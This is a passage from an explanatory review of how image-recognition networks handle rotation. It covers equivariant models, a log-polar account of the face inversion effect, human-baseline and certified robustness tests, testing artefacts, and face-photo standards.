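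Retraining worked better than straightening the images where it was possible. On rotated, resized and slanted letters and digits, accuracy was 56.1% with straightening, 82.1% with training on altered copies, and 83.9% with an equivariant network. Straightening can fail because the most typical-looking orientation is not always the right one. For example, an inverted 6 looks like a 9.

Straightening can also reduce accuracy on pictures that were already upright. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) found the same trade-off when a program chose the angle that gave the most confident answer, which helped with severe rotations but reduced accuracy near upright. Lindner's team added a gate that leaves a picture alone unless it looks unusual, and accepts a turn only if it makes the picture look more typical. The gate preserved most of the accuracy on unaltered pictures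 but missed some pictures that needed turning.

The search is slow because a single picture can take 60 evaluations of the network when size and slant vary too. A better scorer may reduce errors, even if it doesn't make the search faster. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) used large pretrained models to pick the most natural-looking version. Accuracy was 0.3 to 2.3 points higher on upright pictures, and 0.4 to 2.1 points higher on rotated ones, than with programs trained specifically to straighten the pictures in each collection.

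A network could instead learn how rotation changes its embeddings and undo the change internally. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a small network together with a matrix that represents a 36-degree rotation. Applying the matrix repeatedly represents larger rotations, including ones not seen in training. The training digits were rotated at most 72 degrees from upright. Accuracy stayed nearly constant at all angles, whereas a similar network without the matrix failed outside the training range.

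This method needs neither a full set of rotated examples nor a hand-built rotation rule, so it is the most promising answer to Perin and Deny's problem. So far it has worked only on simple pictures. The researchers also left out the digit 9 because it can be confused with a rotated 6, so the test did not include a case where orientation determines the answer.

### A map that turns rotation into a shift

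Garrison Cottrell's group at the University of California, San Diego, thinks that human vision has its own way of partly compensating for rotation, and that a break in this mechanism causes the face inversion effect. The idea dates back to *The face inversion effect and the anatomical mapping from the visual field*, by Gahl, Yuan and colleagues. The group presented its latest version in May 2026, in *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*.

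The account starts from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Its map of the visual field is approximately log-polar. A point at distance r and direction θ from the place where a person is looking lands at about

(log r, θ).

Rotating the picture by an angle α about the point of gaze moves each point on the map from (log r, θ) to (log r, θ + α). Every point moves up the map by the same distance, so an eye or a nose keeps its shape and orientation there. Making the picture s times larger moves every point sideways to (log r + log s, θ). Cottrell explains in *The Model 2.0* that a convolutional network reading this map should therefore tolerate rotation and changes of size, because it already tolerates shifts. The network no longer tolerates ordinary shifts of the picture, so the group trains it with several points of gaze.

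Directions form a circle, but the model's map of them has a top and a bottom edge. It runs from −90 degrees (straight down) through 0 (right), 90 (up) and 180 (left) to 270 (straight down again), so a feature that moves past the top edge reappears at the bottom. If a viewer looks between the eyes of a face and slightly to one side, for example, the nose can be at 260 degrees, just below the top edge.

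| Feature | Upright | Add 180° | Place on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye on the right of the upright picture | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Eye on the left of the upright picture | 180° | 360° | 0° |
| Nose | 260° | 440° | 80° |

The nose stays 80 degrees above one eye but moves from 260 degrees above the other to 100 degrees below it. The features stay intact, but their arrangement changes, which would matter most for telling faces apart. A small tilt does little harm because it moves little of the image past the edge.

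This would explain how people can still use the eyes and mouth of an inverted face, although they rarely see those features upside down. The group also applies the idea to the Thatcher effect, but less convincingly. Inverting a whole Thatcher face about the point of gaze only shifts the altered mouth along the map, so the mouth should look as odd as it did upright.

### Weighing the map against exposure

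*Visual Expertise Explains Image Inversion Effects* describes an earlier test of the model in more detail. The researchers trained two ResNet-50 networks on about 200 photographs of each of 128 people, tilted by no more than 15 degrees. One network received ordinary pictures, and the other received log-polar versions that were blurred away from the point of gaze, as in human vision. The ordinary network recognised about 4% of inverted faces in new photographs of the same people. In the 2026 results, the log-polar network recognised 50% of familiar inverted faces, while a standard network was again near chance.

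The comparison is good evidence that a log-polar map makes inversion less harmful, which may partly explain why people cope with inverted faces better than ordinary networks do. The comparison is weaker evidence that the break in the map causes the remaining difficulty, because both networks had learned only from nearly upright faces. Both also lost a larger share of their accuracy to inversion as they learned to recognize more people, as the exposure account predicts. Log-polar networks trained on car models or dog breeds lost a similar share. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that their network uses the arrangement of features.

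The model did not at first show an inversion effect for unfamiliar faces. In *Re-Modeling the Inverted Face Effect for Unfamiliar Faces*, Cottrell and Kapoor (2025) stored the network's embeddings of new faces with some random noise, then tested whether it could recognise them. It made hardly any errors on inverted faces. The break rearranges an inverted face in the same way at study and at test, so the two embeddings still match. The inversion effect returned only after the researchers added an attractor network, which pulls each embedding towards patterns it has learned, and trained it on upright faces.

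This result favours exposure as the explanation, since training on upright images produced the missing inversion effect. But the memory test may have been too easy, because the stored and tested embeddings differed only by noise. Using different photographs of each person for storage and testing might have produced an inversion effect without the attractor network.

Practice also reduces the inversion effect in humans. Sixteen hours of training with inverted faces more than halved it in the adults Hagen's team studied, presumably without altering the map in their primary visual cortex. Later visual areas could have learned the rearranged pattern, so the break in the map may still make inverted faces harder to learn. On present evidence, exposure explains more of the inversion effect, and the map helps explain why the effect is not larger.

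An experiment with networks could separate the effects of the map and the training by varying each independently. *CyCNN* (2020) describes a network that joins the edges of a polar map into a cylinder, so rotation becomes an unbroken shift. Joining the edges should remove most of the inversion effect, regardless of training. A network that keeps the break between the edges but learns from faces at every angle equally often would be more informative. If its inversion effect disappears, enough training can overcome the break. If some angles remain difficult, and moving the break changes which ones, the map itself limits recognition.

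In people, researchers cannot move the break in the map, but they can keep faces away from it. Each half of the brain maps only one side of the view, so the real map has breaks running both straight up and straight down from the point of gaze. Viewers would look at a dot while a face appeared entirely to its left or right, so neither break would split the arrangement of its features. Turning an upright face on the right by 180 degrees about the dot gives an inverted face on the left. If the breaks cause the inversion effect, it should nearly vanish under these conditions, but if exposure causes it, inverted faces should remain difficult on both sides.

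## Using rotation in robustness tests

A network that loses accuracy on rotated images may still pass a robustness test, depending on the test's standard. The test may require the same answer at every angle, performance no worse than people's, or good enough performance at the angles the system will encounter in use.

### The same answer at every angle

Invariance is the simplest standard to automate because nobody has to label the rotated images. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's answers to related inputs are related as they should be. If a search with a photograph of a mug returns mugs, but the same photograph upside down returns lamps, the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct answer to either search.

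This standard is wrong for any task where the orientation is part of the answer, such as reading an arrow. A model can also be consistent and wrong. In the eye-chart tests by Wasif and colleagues, Gemini's normal mode was the least accurate app, with only 43.0% of its answers right across all the charts. It would still have passed a check for consistency alone, because it gave every letter on a uniform chart the same label in 96% of readings.

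Comparing the apps with each other worked better. An app's agreement with the majority answer correlated closely with its accuracy (r = 0.998 across the eight combinations of app and mode). But this method works only when the majority is right, so it would miss any weakness that most of the models share.

### No worse than people

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, argue that machines often take over visual tasks from people, such as driving, and should cope with at least the same image changes that people can. About 2,000 people saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each one showed a car. The researchers altered the photographs in eight ways, including blur, frost and brightness, and estimated how strong each change could be before human performance fell significantly.

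Within that range, a machine must be at least as accurate as it is on the original images. It must also keep its original answers as often as it does after barely visible changes, which can be checked without correct labels.

None of the eight changes was a rotation. The team measured the strength of a change with an image-quality score that compares each part of a picture with the same part of the original. A half-turn moves almost everything, so the picture would score as nearly destroyed. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 14 changes and 7,718 participants, but also excluded geometric changes for this reason. A rotation test could use the angle to measure strength, because ninety degrees is the same turn for every picture, whereas extra brightness can hide detail in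 a bright photograph and reveal it in a dark one.

For faces, the rule proposed by Hu's team would be too lenient. People do significantly worse on inverted faces, so inversion would fall outside the tolerated range, and a network could pass while guessing. Shen and colleagues avoid this cut-off by comparing people and networks at every strength of change:

index = 1 − (average human lead ÷ average human accuracy).

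People's lead counts as zero wherever the network is ahead, so the network's advantage at one orientation does not cancel its weakness at another. Suppose people match faces with 90% accuracy upright, 80% sideways and 70% inverted, and a network scores 98%, 75% and 50%. People lead by 0, 5 and 20 points, a total of 25, and their scores add up to 240, so the index is 1 − 25/240, or about 0.90. However, if guessing gives 50%, the network does no better than chance on inverted faces, and 0.90 is too high. Subtracting 50 points from every score lowers the index to 1 − 25/90, or about 0.72.

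A rotation test should also state in advance how large a drop in accuracy it allows, such as one point. Hu's team pass a network only if they can be 95% confident that its accuracy did not fall at all. A network whose accuracy had not changed would fail this test about 95% of the time. They estimated that image noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. ResNet-50 failed because the upper limit of the estimated drop, 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or 1.45 points, was above zero.

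The smallest rotation that people notice would be a poor standard for recognition, because people can see that a photograph of a mug is crooked at angles far too small to make the mug hard to recognise. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, measured such thresholds by asking observers to pick the altered one of two pictures. They used the thresholds to judge programs that score image quality, which should ignore differences that nobody can see.

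### Whether people's failures excuse a machine's

One argument for excusing a machine's errors is that society already accepts the errors of the people the machine replaces. Another is that some pictures don't contain the information any system would need to answer correctly.

The second argument is sound, but it applies to only a few of the pictures that people get wrong in an experiment. In the study by Ollikka and colleagues, participants who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds failed to recognise many that they recognised with unlimited time. Short displays help researchers compare visual mechanisms, but outside an experiment, someone such as a passport officer can turn a photograph round. A fairer way to find pictures that people cannot recognise is to give participants unlimited time and let them rotate the image.

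The argument that a machine need only match human performance is weaker for rotation than for most tasks. People struggle with inverted faces largely because they lack practice, and an engineer can easily train a network on them. A mistaken identification also does the same harm even if a human might have made it too. Human performance is therefore a reasonable minimum for a machine that replaces people, but it doesn't justify ignoring errors that a better-trained machine would avoid.

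The human standard can also be stricter than a task requires. People recognise upside-down mugs easily, but a machine that sorts upright mugs on a conveyor belt may never need to.

### Good enough for the orientations in use

The third standard depends on where the system will work. Shahbeigi and Proma (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose that experts on the application, sensors and safety work out the requirements together from a description of the conditions the system is designed for. They write about degraded camera images, but the same approach suits orientation. A phone camera needs to handle sideways pictures, and a camera that watches for accidents needs to handle people lying on the floor.

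This standard avoids sacrificing accuracy to handle angles that never occur. But someone has to predict which angles will occur, and an average over them can hide a serious failure. If a system is wrong on 2% of upright images and 40% of inverted ones, and one image in 1,000 is inverted while the rest are upright, its overall error rate is about 2.04%.

| | Images | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
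| Upright | 999,000 | 2% | 19,980 |
| Inverted | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2.04% | 20,380 |

Suppose a model is run on a million images, 1,000 of them inverted, and its error rate is 2% on upright images and 40% on inverted ones. The average error is 0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 40%, or about 2.04%. Inversion adds less than 0.04 points, so an engineer who wants to lower the average should work on the upright images. But if an error on an inverted image did 50 times as much harm, perhaps because the inverted images showed overturned cars, the 400 errors on inverted images would do about as much harm as the 19,980 on upright ones.

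If an adversary chooses the orientation of every image, it succeeds whenever the system fails on either version, so the error rate is at least 40%. The rate is exactly 40% if the system also fails on the inverted version of every image it gets wrong upright, and 42% if it never gets both versions wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.60, or 41.2%.

Most adversaries control only their own pictures. In a face search like the one in this example, someone who gets their photograph in upside down would raise their chance of being missed from 2% to 40%. The system's average error would hardly change, so routine monitoring would not reveal the problem.

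Rare images also matter when the permitted failure rate is very low. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists the International Electrotechnical Commission's limits for safety-critical parts. In the strictest class, a part in occasional use may fail at most once in 10,000 uses. The inverted images in the example cause 4 errors per 10,000 images. If each error counted as a failure, the system would exceed the limit even with no errors on upright images.

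### Random, worst-case and certified tests

A random test turns each image by angles drawn at random, ideally in the proportions expected in use, and reports the average error. A worst-case test tries many angles for each image and counts the image as correct only if the network is right every time. Let e(x, θ) be 1 if the network is wrong about image x at angle θ, and 0 if it is right. Then

average error = mean over x and θ of e(x, θ)

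worst-case error = mean over x of the largest e(x, θ) at any θ.

Average and worst-case error can differ greatly. A network with a 10% error rate at each of ten angles has a worst-case error of 10% if it always fails on the same images, but 100% if it fails on different images at each angle. A worst-case test can still miss failures that occur between the tested angles.

Certification closes these gaps by proving that no angle in a range changes the answer. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, a program they are developing with aircraft landing systems in mind. As a picture turns, each pixel's brightness follows a curve. The program samples some angles and draws one straight line below the curve and another above it. It then moves the lines apart to allow for the angles it did not sample.

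To do this, it uses a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and a line can change. If the gap is 0.10 in the middle of a one-degree interval and cannot change by more than 0.06 per degree, it is at least 0.10 − 0.06 × 0.5, or 0.07, throughout the interval. The program passes the resulting limits on brightness through the network's layers. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label.

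| Images | Range of rotation | Correct without rotation | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 30° either way | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 10° either way | 74% | 65% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs, 200 categories) | 5° either way | 26% | 13% |

The first two rows come from only 100 images each. The TinyImageNet network had special training for certification. Another TinyImageNet network, without any training for geometric changes, reached 18% on 100 images.

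A certified score is a lower limit on robustness, because the program may fail to find a proof that exists. When Cohen and colleagues divided the MNIST rotation range into six-degree pieces instead of one-degree pieces, the certified share for the same network fell from 98% to 86%.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports that, for other networks and rotations of 0 to 5 degrees, its method certified 61% of MNIST digits, 69% of CIFAR-10 pictures and no traffic signs. Many of the traffic-sign cases timed out, so the zero does not mean that rotation fooled the network every time. For camera tilts of up to 5 degrees up or down, which distort the perspective, the method certified only 5% of the digits and 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

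These ranges are far too small to cover inversion, but inversion does not need certification. An exact half-turn or quarter-turn produces only one new picture, so running the network on it gives a definite answer for that photograph. Certification is useful for continuous ranges, such as the tilt of an aircraft's camera. Its guarantee covers only the tested images.

### Artefacts that look like failures

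A square picture turned by 45 degrees in a frame of the same size loses its corners, about 17% of its area, and leaves black triangles in the corners of the frame. A network may fail because of the missing content or the unfamiliar triangles. Putting the same round mask on every picture, including the upright ones, removes these differences between upright and rotated pictures, though it hides about 21% of the image.

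Most rotations also blur the picture. Unless the turn is a multiple of 90 degrees, the new pixels fall between the old ones, and software has to estimate their brightness by interpolation. The most common method takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Halfway between two black and two white pixels, it produces grey, so a fine pattern can disappear. Cohen and colleagues include this averaging in their certification, so their guarantee does not extend to software that interpolates differently. To limit the blur, testers can rotate a large original before shrinking it. They can also blur the upright picture by the same amount and measure how much accuracy drops.

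Using a vertical flip instead of a 180-degree rotation can make the labels wrong. Rotation turns the letter b into a q, while a vertical flip turns it into a p.

Alignment software can undo a rotation, so testers should save the image that reaches the network and report results for both the network alone and the whole system.

The choice of pictures matters too. Ollikka and colleagues left out objects such as balls, which look the same from every side, and pens, which have no clear upright position. Niu and colleagues showed doubtful photographs to three people at all four orientations and discarded those that at least two people got wrong. Discarding these photographs keeps the questions fair but also raises the human score, because the remaining pictures were chosen partly for people's success on them.

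Missing answers can also distort a score. Ollikka's team left out a few pictures that Gemini refused to answer for safety reasons. If refusals were more common for rotated pictures, leaving them out would make a model look more robust than it is.

### When rotation changes the right answer

A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, a W looks like an M, and a left-pointing arrow points right. A tester who keeps the original label will mark a correct answer as wrong. Training on rotated copies with the original labels is worse, because the training set contains nearly identical pictures with different labels, which the network cannot learn to tell apart.

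Wang and colleagues solved this in their test of rotated strings by giving each pair of pictures two labels, one for each orientation. For ordinary pictures whose meaning changes when rotated, two people checked each pair, and the team removed pairs without a stable second meaning.

They used only half-turns, which usually give a definite new reading. At 90 degrees, a 6 is neither clearly a 6 nor clearly a 9, so a test at every angle would have to add a third label for "unclear" or leave such angles out.

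Metamorphic testing can handle these cases if it requires the answer to change with the rotation. When a picture of an E that points right turns 90 degrees counter-clockwise, the answer should change from "right" to "up". A model that always answers "right" passes an invariance test but fails this one. A model that always named the opposite direction would pass this test with every answer wrong, so at least some of the pictures need correct labels.

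### Finding the cause of a drop

Once the artefacts are under control, five experiments can help to separate exposure-driven dependence from a representational gap.

1. **Sweep the angles.** Measure accuracy every 15 degrees or so, as a share of the upright accuracy above chance. Test image-plane and depth rotation separately.
2. **Compare categories.** Choose categories with similar upright accuracy, and check whether one loses much more than the others.
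3. **Retrain with rotated images.** Use every angle that matters, and keep the number of upright images the same. Give a second copy of the network an equal amount of extra training on upright images, to check that the rotations caused any improvement.
4. **Hold out some categories.** Rotate only half of the categories in training and test the others at the new angles. Then swap the halves.
5. **Compare errors with people's.** Show people the same pictures briefly, followed by a mask, and check whether the network fails on the same ones. The agreement between people shows how much agreement to expect.

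| Result | What it points to | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy dips at 45° but recovers at 90° and 180° | Probably blur or lost corners | Correct the test and repeat it |
| One category loses much more than the others | Unclear: its members may be more alike, or its photographs more consistently upright | Retrain on rotated images of that category |
| Retraining removes the drop | Exposure-driven dependence | Train on all the angles expected in use |
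| Retraining helps only the categories that were rotated | Exposure-driven dependence that does not transfer | Rotate every category, build in tolerance, or straighten the picture |
| A drop remains, but another design has none after the same training | Representational gap between the two designs | Use the other design, or straighten the picture |
| After retraining, the network matches people's accuracy but fails on different pictures | Possible representational gap between the network and people | Find out what the missed pictures have in common, and add training images that vary in that respect |

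A drop in performance that remains after retraining on rotated images does not by itself show a gap, because the network may be too small or the training too short. Testers should first check that the network has learned the rotated training images. Gaps are easier to establish between two networks than between a network and people, because researchers can give two networks exactly the same images.

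A network's failure on held-out categories does not prove that it differs from people. Jolicoeur's participants got faster at naming the rotated drawings they had practised, but not new ones. People also bring a lifetime of other experience to such tasks, and no retraining experiment has matched that experience.

Qiu and colleagues gave nine people 60 pairs of letters from five sets of characters and asked whether one could be a rotated copy of the other. The participants made no mistakes and took between two and three seconds per pair. The team concluded that the models' errors on this task show a real limitation of their vision. The human results show that the questions had clear answers, but not whether the models lacked suitable training or would fail even with it.

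Users of a commercial model usually cannot retrain it, so they can measure its sensitivity to rotation but not establish the cause. They may still be able to turn images upright before giving them to the model. *Seeing Straight* (2025) reports that doing this with documents nearly doubled the accuracy of one text-reading program, Tesseract, and almost quadrupled that of another, docTR. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, gained very little because it already read rotated pages fairly well. This correction suits documents because they nearly always have one correct orientation.

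### What standards and official guidance require

Official rules on face photographs deal with orientation mainly by limiting how far the head may be rotated. Gentric (2021), of the face-recognition company IDEMIA, gives limits of 8 degrees of roll either way and 5 degrees of yaw or pitch. Roll is a sideways tilt of the head, which looks like image-plane rotation in a frontal photograph. Yaw (turning left or right) and pitch (nodding) are rotations in depth.

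ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5*, the international standard for measuring face image quality, sets requirements for software that measures how closely a photograph matches a standard face picture. It applies to photographs for identity documents, photographs people provide when they enrol in a system, and photographs taken for an immediate check. The measures include yaw, pitch and roll, according to the University of Reading's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think*. The standard covers how software inspects a single photograph, not how accurately a recognition system must identify a rotated face.

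NIST, the US government's measurement institute, tests software that detects image defects, and reports that roll is among the measures developers implement most often. Yang (2025), in *FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, gives the example of a passport-photo program that detects a turned head and prompts the person to face forward.

These rules follow the third standard, but they control the orientations in use instead of predicting them. That works well at a passport office, where a person can retake the photograph, but it does not help with a video of a crowd or a picture that someone else supplies.

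The checking software needs its own rotation test, because a program that measured only the slope of the line between the eyes would accept an upside-down photograph.
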